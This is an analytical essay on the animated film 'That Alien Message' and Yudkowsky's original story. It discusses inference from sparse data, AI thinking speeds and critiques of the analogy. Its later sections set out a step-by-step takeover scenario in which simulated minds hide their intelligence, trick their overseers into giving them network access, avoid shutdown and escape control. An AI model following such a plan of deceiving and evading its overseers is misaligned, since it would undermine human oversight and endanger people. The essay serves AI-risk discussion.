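# "That Alien Message": the Rational Animations film of Eliezer Yudkowsky's story

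## The 2008 story and the film made from it

*That Alien Message* is a short animated film that the YouTube channel Rational Animations released on 7 September 2024. It adapts a story of the same name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published online on 22 May 2008. Both are parables about the danger of building a mind much cleverer than its makers.

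The film is set in a world like ours, except that people are much smarter. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star every 1.005 seconds, timed so that the pattern lines up only when seen from Earth. The flickers encode a picture, one yes-or-no signal at a time. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third, and from the first few the world's physicists work out the laws of another universe with five dimensions. After a thousand years of pictures, they can make out the senders, tentacled beings who are not very intelligent and are trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The people conclude that their own universe is a simulation, meaning a world that a computer calculates moment by moment, and that the senders own the computer and could switch it off. Time also runs far faster inside the simulation than outside. The people hide their intelligence, persuade the senders to connect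 them to the outside internet, and use forged messages to get proteins made that assemble into tiny self-replicating machines. The senders suspect nothing, and the plan is complete within a few of their days.

The people stand for a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks, and the senders stand for the humans who develop it. Like the people in the story, such an AI runs on a computer that somebody else controls, learns about the outside only from the data it receives, and may think much faster than those watching it. Yudkowsky gives humans the AI's role, which makes it much harder to assume that the AI will stay where its makers put it, since few readers would assume that of a planet full of Einsteins with a thousand years to think.

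### An essay about Einstein

Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote a long series of blog posts about how to reason well, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the discussion site he started. In *Rationality*, Bensinger describes the 2015 ebook of these posts as an introduction to ideas behind LessWrong, the institute and much of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

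The story was one of these posts. In the book, it appears in the sequence *Science and Rationality*, between two posts about physics, "Einstein's Speed" and "My Childhood Role Model". In "Einstein's Speed", published the day before the story, Yudkowsky argued that Einstein arrived at general relativity, his theory of gravity, with almost no experimental data. There was a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used it only to check the answer. Einstein relied instead on a sense of what physical laws are generally like, which he got from the laws already known and which ruled out most of the candidates before he started.

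Two terms make that argument more exact, and the story leans on both. A bit is a single yes-or-no signal, in this case one star getting brighter or dimmer. It is also a unit of information, the amount that cuts uncertainty in half, so that three bits can pick out one possibility from eight and thirty can pick out one from about a billion. The two senses come apart when a signal is predictable, since a flicker that everybody expected tells them almost nothing. Each picture in the story consists of 4,194,304 bits in the first sense and a good many fewer in the second, because neighbouring parts of a picture look alike. (The second group of 32 flickers differs from the first in only seven places.)

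A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. If the right theory has a prior of one in a billion, it needs about thirty bits of evidence to reach even odds, but with a prior of one in eight, it needs only about three. Yudkowsky suggests that Einstein needed very little new data because his feel for the character of physical law worked as a good prior.

Partway through *That Alien Message* (2008), after the seventh picture has arrived and the physics is settled, Yudkowsky interrupts the fiction to give his moral, that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of what he observed. The people in the story, with a whole planet's brainpower and ten years for each picture, do much better, but Yudkowsky says they too fall far short of the theoretical limit. He also makes his best-known claim here, that a superintelligence with a webcam would think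 of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

The story then resumes, and its ending gives the lesson about AI. The people escape, and the senders never grasp what it meant "that we were smarter than them, and thought faster". Just before that line, a joke connects the story to the argument in the middle of the essay. The senders have their own would-be rationalists, who go around saying that there is a bound on how much information anyone can extract from sensory data, the same remark Yudkowsky had been answering in that argument. The remark is true, but the bound is too high to protect anyone, and the senders who take comfort in it lose.

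Well before the film was made, several readers of *That Alien Message* missed that the story was about AI. In the comments, one asked whether the Earth people were collectively the AI, and another reader confirmed that they were. A third worked out the subject only three paragraphs from the end. A fourth gave up about three-quarters of the way through and went back after a comment mentioned the twist. Another commenter asked Yudkowsky to move the moral to the end, because people would reach it, think the story was over and stop reading. When LessWrong members reread the essays together in 2012, the summary in the *SEQ RERUN* entry for the story covered Einstein, cryptographers and the falling apple but didn't mention AI.

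### The studio and the script

Emanuele Ascani, who posts online as "Writer", and his partner Michela Biancini started Rational Animations as a two-person project in February 2021. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, Writer (2021) said the aim was to bring ideas about rationality and effective altruism to a broader audience through high-quality animated videos. He also said he would like to turn LessWrong articles into videos, including old "historic" posts, and asked readers for suggestions. He said he would credit the authors but would not urge viewers to join LessWrong, because he feared a large audience would swamp it.

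Rational Animations has since shifted its emphasis toward AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Ascani now describes it as a fully remote nonprofit studio with a strong focus on that subject. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, listed AI and AI risk first among the subjects of the videos that one of its grants would support.

The studio had animated Yudkowsky's writing before, sometimes word for word, as with "The Power of Intelligence", but it wanted a new text for this film. Arthur Frost wrote the script, including its cuts to the original, and Yudkowsky reviewed it. The film runs for about twelve minutes, according to the chapter times in Summyt's *That Alien Message*, a machine-made summary of the video. The fiction writer Alicorn had already turned Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" into a longer story, "Starwink", in 2020.

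### What changed between the two

Frost removed the essay from the middle of the story, including the webcam and the apple and the passage on Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on the data. In the film, characters give the argument in a short scene, at a fraction of its original length. Forty years after the first picture, children ask how anyone could have learned so much from so little, and the old people explain that most of the mathematics already existed, that each bit can at most halve one's uncertainty, and that they had assumed the patterns would tend to be simple. That last assumption is a prior, though nobody in the film uses the word.

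The film drops the point Yudkowsky called his moral. In 2008 he used Einstein to show how much evidence even the best human mind wastes. In the film, Einstein appears on a hillside looking at the stars, and the film later uses him as reassurance that theory can run ahead of experiment, since he worked out relativity with century-old mathematics and then had to wait years for a test. The film also leaves out the joke about the senders' rationalists, which makes sense because without the essay the joke would have nothing to refer back to.

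In the story, the hardware melts whenever people try to build a powerful AI. Yudkowsky admits that this is not really important to the plot, but without it a civilisation of geniuses with that much time would build an AI of its own, and there would be no flesh-and-blood people left to follow. Frost drops the device without explaining why the people don't build an AI, and few viewers of a film this length are likely to notice. But the melting hardware was the only place in the fictional part of the story where the term "AI" occurred, and the discussion of superintelligence was in the essay, which is also cut. As a result, nothing in the script identifies AI as the subject of the parable.

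The people are less strange in the film than in the story. Yudkowsky's people have an average IQ of 140 through gene selection, and in the later millennia nine cloned supergeniuses run Earth while nearly everyone else is frozen. Frost makes them "a fair bit smarter" without saying how, and leaves a skeleton crew of "the best and the brightest" on watch. These changes were probably wise, because the IQ figure distracted some readers in 2008. One commenter stopped reading at 140 because an average IQ is 100 by definition. Another reader sarcastically suggested that the lesson might be a eugenics programme for crushing our creators, and others argued about the physicist Richard Feynman's test scores.

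The film is also warmer in tone. Frost's narrator teases the audience, saying that everyone panics at the flickering stars, then "just kidding", they get to work. The narrator repeats the joke by claiming that ten years later the world has forgotten all about it. Both versions start with "they" and change to "we" before the senders come into view, which puts the audience inside the conspiracy. The film's narrator makes the switch openly, by inviting viewers to imagine themselves as these people. The film also shortens the time scale and gives the people a plainer motive, the fear that the senders will shut them down. One viewer who read the 2008 text after watching the film found its Earth "a slight bit on the mean side" by comparison, which seems fair. Yudkowsky's version calls the sender who mixes the fatal vials an "unsuspecting schmuck", while in Frost's the people get the same result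 with a few polite emails.

### A parable without its key

The published script never mentions AI, and the finished video does not seem to either. A chapter-by-chapter summary of the video by the program Summyt describes a people breaking out of a simulated universe, and it continues to the closing line about being smarter and thinking faster. An automatic summary beneath the script on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement, gives the same account. Neither summary mentions a second meaning.

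Human viewers did better, though not all of them were sure the story was about AI. On LessWrong, under the post in which the studio published Frost's script, one wrote "I assume this is meant to illustrate AI risk." Another asked how cryonic suspension, the freezing of people for later revival, fitted the metaphor. Someone replied that it hardly does, but that the plot takes so long that something has to explain how a society could stay stable throughout. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenters under Frost's script took the AI reading for granted and argued over whether the analogy was any good.

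These viewers are about as well prepared for the film as any could be, since most people on either site already know who Yudkowsky is and what worries him. Others may gather from the channel that the film is about AI safety, as seems to have happened with a commenter on the 2008 story who came "from the dog AI safety youtuber" (the channel's mascots are dogs). Someone who finds the film through a YouTube recommendation, without this background, gets a good science-fiction story about clever prisoners and dim jailers, and will quite likely side with the prisoners.

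## How the film infers a world's physics from a few pictures

The people in the film start with flickering stars and work out the physics of another universe in forty years, from only four pictures. They guess at a structure, then check the guess against later signals. Most of the steps are more reasonable than the result sounds.

### From flickers to pictures

The people start with one flicker every 1.005 seconds, each either bright or dim. They cut this string into pieces of various lengths and find that pieces of 32 look alike. Two random groups of 32 would differ in about sixteen places. In *That Alien Message* the first two differ in seven, a match that close would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The people also divide each group into four chunks of 8, because some chunks turn up much more often than others.

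After 16,384 flickers, or a little over four and a half hours, the message starts to repeat itself with small differences. That is 512 groups of 32, so the people guess that they have seen one row of a picture and that the next has begun. Each group would then be one cell, and its four chunks would give the strength of four primary colours, where our screens use three. The people must also work out how the eight signals in each chunk encode a number. We would normally read them as 0 to 255. Yudkowsky's people settle on −64 to 191, because that range makes neighbouring cells most alike and keeps doing so as new signals arrive. Frost keeps this step but leaves out the numbers, and shows the picture turning from static into smooth gradients.

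The first grid is complete after 256 rows of 512 cells. At 32 bits a cell, it contains 4,194,304 bits, which take about 49 days to arrive.

After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a flat snapshot of a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is the starting state of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change step by step according to a fixed rule, and the people are meant to run it. They try many rules on their largest computers and get nothing intelligible. Both theories fit the first grid but lead to different predictions about the second, which arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits are enough to decide between them.

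That is only about two minutes of flickering, but it can be enough. Suppose the snapshot theory predicts each new bit with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while the automaton theory does no better than chance. After 128 bits, the odds will typically have shifted by a factor of about fifty billion in favor of the snapshot theory.

The physicists work out the laws of motion from the later grids. One picture gives the positions of objects, and two give their velocities. Acceleration takes three, since it is the difference between two velocities (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁, for positions at equal intervals), so the physicists have to revise their equations after the third grid. The fourth could have shown that changes in acceleration matter too, but in the story they don't seem to. The fifth looks almost exactly as predicted, by a theory based on four grids that total 16,777,216 bits, or about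 two megabytes, which is less than many phone photos.

### Why the students see only 32 rows

A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit any data, including its coincidences, and then fail on new data. Statisticians call this overfitting. In the story, some people build complicated models that match the whole first grid, but everyone assumes those models are worthless.

The people guard against overfitting by withholding data. Every so often they show bright students who have never seen the message its first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224. The students can't have adjusted their theories to fit rows they haven't seen, so a good prediction is evidence that they have found a real pattern. When the second grid starts, some physicists isolate themselves with only its beginning and try to predict the rest.

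The test is weaker than it looks within a single picture, because neighbouring rows are so similar that just copying the last row would work fairly well for a while. A better measure is how much more accurate the physics is than copying. A whole new grid is harder to predict without understanding the physics, especially once objects have started to speed up or slow down, so the fifth grid is the best evidence the people have.

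### How much one flicker can tell

The old people in the film say that each bit can "at most" halve one's uncertainty, which is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's version is that a bit cannot be *expected* to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If one of the two signals is unlikely, receiving it can eliminate more than half.

If only one of eight equally probable theories predicts that the next star will brighten, the star has a 1/8 chance of brightening. That would rule out the other seven theories, removing 7/8 of the probability and supplying three bits of information. Seven times out of eight the star dims instead, which rules out one theory and supplies about 0.19 bits. On average, the flicker removes about 22% of the probability and supplies 0.54 bits. The best average comes from a signal that is equally likely to brighten or dim, which always removes half the probability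 and supplies one bit. Over sixteen million flickers the rare large gains average out, so Frost's mistake doesn't harm the plot.

The limit is very high in any case, since sixteen million bits could in principle pick out one possibility from a set whose size is a number with about five million digits. Even if compression shrank the repetitive pictures to a hundredth of their size, the remaining 160,000 bits would be more than enough to specify a few equations.

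Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction to describe what it would take to reach the limit. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth as much weight. The method then discards every program whose output contradicts the data and predicts the next signal from the rest. No real computer can carry it out, because some programs run forever without producing anything and there is no general way to tell which.

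The story's ideal method, which requires infinite computing power, is to simulate every universe with simple physics and look for those containing an Earth whose stars flicker in this order. It would use any feature of the message that correlates even slightly with the senders' world, including which stars they chose. The people learn nothing from the choice of stars, and after years of work they have two main theories, whereas the ideal method would weigh every possible theory. Yudkowsky therefore puts them far below the limit. He would even bet that no superintelligence will come close to it, though not at extreme odds.

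A high ceiling on how much information the data could hold rules out the objection that the data could not possibly contain the answer, but it doesn't show that a real mind could get much further than the people do. That also depends on how much of the data bears on the question and how much computing it would take to find the answer.

### The falling apple

The falling apple, which is in the story but not the film, has drawn the most detailed criticism of this kind of inference. In April 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, set out to show that Yudkowsky's claim about the webcam was wrong, or at least misleading. titotal took the claim to mean that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of a superintelligence's list of hypotheses, and that one frame plus a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's wording is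 weaker. He says only that relativity would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration". titotal answers that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and that what matters is whether the AI has learned something it can use.

titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach an AI a great deal. It might work out from two of them that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and from three that objects can accelerate. After that the returns fall quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a falling apple shows almost nothing that the first twenty didn't. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on is no better than a cheap one.

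The larger problem is that a falling apple is a bad experiment. Newton's law is that all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against it. For apples of 0.1 kg held half a metre apart, the attraction is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The figure in titotal's post is about ten times smaller, apparently because titotal used the force as the acceleration. As a result, the post gives five days for the apples to collide in empty space, when the answer is nearer thirty hours. Even with the correction, a webcam could not detect the movement. In ten seconds each apple would move a little over a billionth of a metre, hundreds of thousands of times less than the width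 of a pixel, and a gentle breeze would push on it billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational force between objects in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a housing to keep out draughts.

Many other laws would fit the video just as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or objects might speed up by themselves unless something stops them. To prefer Newton's law of gravity, the AI has to suppose that an off-camera object is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. Even then, it could not tell whether gravity weakens with the square of distance or the cube, because the Earth's pull changes by less than one part in a million over a one-metre fall.

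titotal also played a trick on readers. The post opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and invites them to think about how an AI might deduce relativity from the two. Both pictures are computer graphics, and the software that made them included no law of gravity of either kind.

The best reply from LessWrong readers was about what "simple" means. titotal had argued that anyone simulating a falling apple would program in a constant downward pull and leave relativity out. One reader answered that this confuses being easy to compute with being short to state, and that Solomonoff induction favors only laws that are short to state. The theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together is short to write down but very hard to calculate with. General relativity might likewise be short for a mind as comfortable with curved space as we are with flat space. Since a webcam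 couldn't detect any difference between how an apple falls under the two theories, the choice between them would depend on the prior. titotal conceded that relativity was a natural step for Einstein, who knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light, but doubted that it would be natural for a mind with three pictures. The reader then declined to defend the three-frame claim.

Another reader thought that the laws of physics would fit in under a kilobyte of code, while a few images hold megabytes. But the laws alone don't generate a picture. The hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which connects the laws to what the observer receives. Here it would have to specify a camera, on a planet the size of Earth, pointed at a fruit. That may take far more code than the laws do. Solomonoff induction penalizes total length, so it could favor a world with messier physics and a shorter bridge rule.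 The defender guessed that a megabyte would cover the bridge rule. The dispute stopped there because nobody did the calculation.

titotal seems right that three frames could not give anyone much reason to believe in Newtonian gravity, let alone relativity. Whether relativity might be somewhere on a superintelligence's list is a much weaker claim, and it could well be true.

Most of this does not affect the film directly. Frost's people get four full grids and forty years, and the fifth grid tests only whether they can predict the motion of what they see, which is a smaller achievement than finding the deepest law behind it. But the point about redundancy applies, because "sixteen million bits" is a count of flickers, not information. The point about rival laws also applies, because four pictures of moving objects cannot reveal forces that never visibly move anything. The script's claim that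 the people have "practically the entire physics of another universe" is therefore too strong. Frost partly admits this later, when the people still don't fully understand the five-dimensional world and learn a great deal from the senders' own experiments. No one in the film considers whether the senders might be showing them a cartoon.

### What the people already knew

The people start with relevant knowledge, which is probably the most important fact about their success. They have lived among solid objects, know that distant things look smaller, and can draw on centuries of mathematics. The film's bridge rule, which flattens a five-dimensional scene onto a grid, extends what painters know about showing a solid scene on a flat surface. The film's old people make the same point about the mathematics. Yudkowsky argues that mathematicians would have invented the tools even if nobody had ever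 seen a flat picture of a solid scene. That may be true of vector spaces, but it's harder to know which tools to use without living in a world that resembles the one in the picture.

The same issue came up on LessWrong after a team at Cornell built a program that found laws of motion in measurements of swinging pendulums. One reader cited it in support of the falling-apple claim. A sceptic replied that you can make any such program look clever by giving it 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis, then being amazed when it finds the last one. The team had supplied positions and velocities instead of raw video, chosen heavy parts so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program to look for quantities that stay constant. Yudkowsky agreed with the sceptic and called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

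In Stanisław Lem's 1968 novel *His Master's Voice*, by contrast, scientists on a secret American project study what seems to be a message in a stream of neutrinos from space. They make a strange substance from one fragment of it, but they never learn what the message means, or even whether it is one. The narrator, a mathematician, comes to see it as an inkblot test, in which each theory reveals more about the scientist than about the senders. Because the signal repeats itself, the scientists get no new data to check their theories against. Yudkowsky's people have a much easier task, because their senders transmit pictures of moving objects and keep sending more.

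LessWrong members tried a small version of the exercise in June 2022, when one of them posted *Contest: An Alien Message* with a binary file for the others to decode. One solver said that reading the file as 64-bit floating-point numbers, a standard way for computers to store decimals, saved a lot of time. The solver then noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one, and eventually found two short formulas that kept recurring, one of which multiplies neighbouring numbers and adds 1. According to *Challenge*, a harder sequel, readers had solved the earlier puzzle "pretty quickly". Another member was disappointed that the encoding was so trivial, which seems a fair complaint. The contest showed that people can find a short rule in unexplained data, but it helped that they used the same kind of computer as the alien.

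### An AI that has never heard of Einstein

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a direct test of whether an AI could repeat Einstein's feat. He suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Such a model could draw on a large body of existing physics, so its situation would be much closer to Einstein's than to that of an AI with only a webcam.

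*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that an ordinary model told to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably leave out what came later. Disguising the problem is not enough either. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers asked a model which of two candidate theories reinterpreted the existing physics, as Einstein's did. When they replaced all the names, its accuracy over five test cases fell from 87% to about 50%, no better than guessing, but on relativity it stayed at 100% because the model could recognise the algebra.

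Several teams have therefore built models from old text alone. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) came closest to Hassabis's date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, they trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and tested its grasp of language and whether its knowledge stopped at the cutoff date. Zhang's *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (2026) covers attempts at physics, relaying results from an article in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it clues such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed, imitating the sound of old physics without following the argument. Nick Levine and colleagues stopped their text at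 1930, but their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because of misdated documents and scanning errors, and leaks like these could invalidate a future success.

Zhang also describes an experiment closer to the film. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model the motions of many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. It produced a different wrong law for each system. The film's physicists say that a theory that predicts well will probably keep doing so, and "that's all there is to it". But the reason for wanting one simple law is that it should also hold in the next system, and this model had not found one.

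Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that failures of this sort are inherent to language models. He thinks Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by compressing observations, and needed a leap to new premises that these models cannot make. Yudkowsky starts from the same shortage of data but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a good enough prior makes up for it. Tests of the old-text models can't yet settle the disagreement, because these models are small and were trained on far less text than the leading ones, which makes their failures weak evidence about a stronger system.

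The leading AI models are already very good at the reasoning part of physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a top physicist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, after finding errors in some of the official answers. But AI's most famous results of 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, have been in mathematics, which doesn't need new observations as physics does. Marcela Carena, who runs Canada's Perimeter Institute for theoretical physics, says in *AI Has Upended Mathematics. Is Physics Next?* (Chang, 2026) that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe the real world.

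## How the film gets from fast thinking to takeover

A thousand years after the first flicker, the people can see who is sending the pictures. From here on, the film's plot is an argument in five steps:

1. The senders think more slowly than the people, and less well.
2. The senders could switch off the simulation at any time.
3. If the people hide how clever they are, the senders will connect them to an outside network.
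4. Through that network, the people can learn the senders' science and go beyond it.
5. They can then get self-replicating machines built outside, under their own control.

If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a one in three chance, although an AI might still take over by some other route.

The plot depends much more on the people's speed than on their intelligence. They are not vastly cleverer than the senders. They rate the senders' best minds as equal to their own average college students, and the senders have built a computer that can run a universe.

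### A century every second

By the time the people are ready to have their machines made, they have been working for a million years, and only 167 minutes have passed for the senders. The speed ratio, meaning how much time passes for the people while one unit passes for the senders, is therefore

(1,000,000 years × 525,960 minutes per year) / 167 minutes ≈ 3.15 billion.

This agrees with another figure in the script, that a new frame arrives every ten years. A million years therefore brings 100,000 frames, and 100,000 frames in 167 minutes is ten a second, a sensible rate for video, though a little jerky. At that rate, each second for the senders is a century for the people.

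The people recognise a lesson in saying "rock" from a thousand years of pictures, which is ten seconds of footage. If a sender waits one second for an answer, the people have a hundred years to draft it. After half an hour, or 180,000 years for the people, they have learned to talk a little and the senders have decided on the network connection. The people then study the network for five minutes, or 30,000 years. That leaves about 790,000 years for the senders' science and the rest of the plan.

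The 100,000 frames studied over a million years come to about 52 gigabytes, roughly one Blu-ray disc. The network connection is slow too, at one bit per second, so a one-megabyte physics paper would take three months to arrive. But to the senders, the same connection carries about 3 billion bits per second, and a network administrator ought to notice the traffic.

The proteins then take three more days to make, which the narrator calls "lifetimes in ours". At the film's ratio, three days is about 26 million years, or more than 300,000 lifetimes. The ratio is even higher in the 2008 text of *That Alien Message*, at about 60 billion, where three days for the senders is half a billion years for Yudkowsky's people. At that ratio, with ten years per frame, the senders' video would have to run at about 190 frames a second.

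Current AI is far below either ratio. METR, a group of AI evaluators, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (last updated May 2026) that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 work tasks to 48 hired professionals and four AI agents. The agents took at least 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast, but they did worse work and sometimes made up data. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports more than 11 times the speed of experts on office tasks such as presentations and spreadsheets.

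Yudkowsky uses a much smaller speedup than the film does when he writes about real hardware. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. They assume it takes a thousand switches to match one firing, and conclude that a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times as fast as a brain.

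| | Speed ratio | Time inside during three days outside |
|---|---|---|
| The story | about 60 billion | 500 million years |
| The film | about 3 billion | 26 million years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 10,000 | 82 years |
| GPT-5.2 on office tasks, according to OpenAI | over 11 | over 33 days |
| Agents tested by Wang and colleagues | about 8.5 | 26 days |

At 10,000 to one, the narrator's "lifetimes" would be about right.

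The real figures are much lower than chip speeds suggest because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through the whole network in sequence. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through the arithmetic for an earlier generation of models. A model with 100 layers, each needing two matrix multiplications that take at least 100 microseconds each, takes about 20 milliseconds per token. That is 50 tokens a second, not far from human reading speed. Better hardware could raise the number a great deal, and *LLMs can be faster*, on the essayist Gwern's website, points out that no law of nature limits AI to the speed of human thought.

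Developers can also run many copies at once, but that helps only with some kinds of work. METR explains that a thousand workers can divide up a search through a huge text, but not a hard debugging job where each fix reveals the next problem. The film's people have the advantage in both kinds of work, because they have a whole planet of minds and a million years to do things one after another.

*Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, which uses a similar comparison to explain AI risk, concedes that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient. An AI that worked at our pace but had much better ideas could be just as hard to control. But the humans' plan in the film does need speed. If they thought only ten times faster than the senders, their million years would last 100,000 years for the senders, and surely one of the senders would check on the humans in that time.

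### Why the people want out

The people in Yudkowsky's story worry mainly about who is in charge, because they think "that much power and that much stupidity" is a dangerous combination. They mention shutdown only as a possible accident, when they decide not to probe the simulation for bugs. Frost keeps both worries and adds that the senders could shut the people down on purpose, which puts them in danger for as long as they stay in the simulation.

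This brings the film closer to the usual argument about AI. An AI doesn't have to fear death to have a reason to avoid shutdown. It can't pursue its goal while it is off, so almost any long-term goal gives it some reason to keep running. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

It also makes the people easier to forgive. They are acting in self-defence, although the senders have never threatened them. Nobody in the film proposes telling the senders the truth and asking them to leave the computer on. Neither the film nor the story shows what happens to the senders afterwards.

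### "A really bad analogy"

The most detailed criticism of the film itself came from titotal, the computational physicist who had already disputed the falling-apple example. In a comment under *That Alien Message* on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after the film's release, titotal called it a fun story but "a really bad analogy for AI risk".

One complaint is that the people have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, while an AI gets "whatever scraps we give it". On this view, humans will tend to have more computing power than an AI until it has taken over part of the world, so it can't have the equivalent of thousands of years of experiments. The point is good, though "scraps" understates what companies now spend on their models. The senders can apparently run a universe at three billion times their own speed without checking what it is doing, whereas an AI company pays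 for every hour its model runs.

titotal also thought it ridiculous that the people work out how the senders reproduce from a video of them touching a rock, since too many kinds of creature could touch a rock. That seems right, but the takeover doesn't depend on it. The people do need to predict how the senders will behave, and once the senders can hear them, they can test their guesses.

The third complaint is that the people appear to be the first minds the senders have dealt with. A real superintelligence would come after many weaker AIs, some of which would have misbehaved and put everyone on guard. In titotal's version, the first message from the stars would warn that the last people the senders contacted had got many senders killed, and that the senders would delete these people if they caused any trouble.

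Events in 2026 partly support this. In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gyges argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026) that this one big incident was enough to make companies watch their agents more closely, and that no others on that scale have followed. Four months without another is not much evidence, but the senders in the film never have even one such incident to warn them.

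How many warnings we get depends partly on how fast AI improves. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would leave little time to learn from weaker systems, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan.

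Two people replied to titotal in defence of the film. mako yass said that no analogy is strong enough to reason from directly, so a list of mismatches doesn't make this one bad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that it was a poor analogy for AI risk but found it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for the narrower claim that very superhuman AIs would threaten our existence if they were misaligned and we had no other serious countermeasures. This claim is easier to defend because it leaves open whether anyone will build such an AI and whether its goals will be bad.

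### What the senders never try

The senders own the computer but use it only to send pictures. They could save a copy of the simulation, read the people's plans, or rewind it to an earlier century. They could also pause it, which would cancel the people's advantage in speed.

AI developers have more control than the senders use. They choose what a model learns from, test copies of it, study its internal workings and retrain it when they dislike the result. The film's civilisation grew up unobserved, so it is a poor comparison for an AI model.

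These tools may not be good enough. Paul Christiano, who invented the standard method of training models on human feedback, expects that better grading and fixes for cheating will help with the next few generations of models. But in the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gives no single current approach a better than even chance of letting us control a superintelligence. He was talking about real systems, not the film, but his estimate is a reason to doubt that the senders' carelessness is the whole problem.

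Another mismatch is that the people wanted to live and be free long before the stars flickered, whereas an AI's goals come from its training. Gyges, also writing about AI in general, thinks developers have mostly solved this: models that learn to follow instructions do follow them, and smarter ones get better at working out what you meant. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how far the good behaviour of today's models is evidence about future ones that far outnumber and outthink us. The film doesn't address this question, because its people start out with a motive to escape.

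The film also has them go a million years without a traitor. Yudkowsky saw that this needed explaining, so his nine clones are "known to work well together" and are supervised by computer safeguards. The clones resemble copies of one AI model more closely than Frost's crew does. In a 2023 exchange with Kokotajlo, titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate, since some would surely betray the others in return for human help. Such betrayal seems more likely if rival companies built the superintelligences than if they were all copies of a single model.

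The senders' decision to connect the people to the internet seems more realistic now than it did in 2008, when it was natural to imagine an AI that had to persuade someone to let it out of a sealed box. Companies now willingly give AI agents access to the web and sell them as products.

### Waiting for the laboratory

The last step of the plan takes place in a laboratory, where thinking fast helps less. A year before the film, titotal had looked into this while investigating another of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which an AI wipes us out with microscopic machines made of a diamond-like material.

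titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, followed a group of scientists who had tried to take the first steps towards such machines. Their theorists designed a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In an early simulation of the best version, it failed four times out of five, because the atoms came away again with the tool. A later and more advanced simulation had it working every time. The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, then spent ten months on diamond and got no more than a few blurry images. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether the atoms had landed, and the team switched to silicon.

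titotal concluded that an AI trying to do this in secret would face a dilemma. If it relied on people in a lab, it would have to go at their pace. If it wanted to do without them, it would need an automated lab, which people would have to build. Simulation would not get it out of this, because the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything complicated, and even good approximations can take weeks on a supercomputer.

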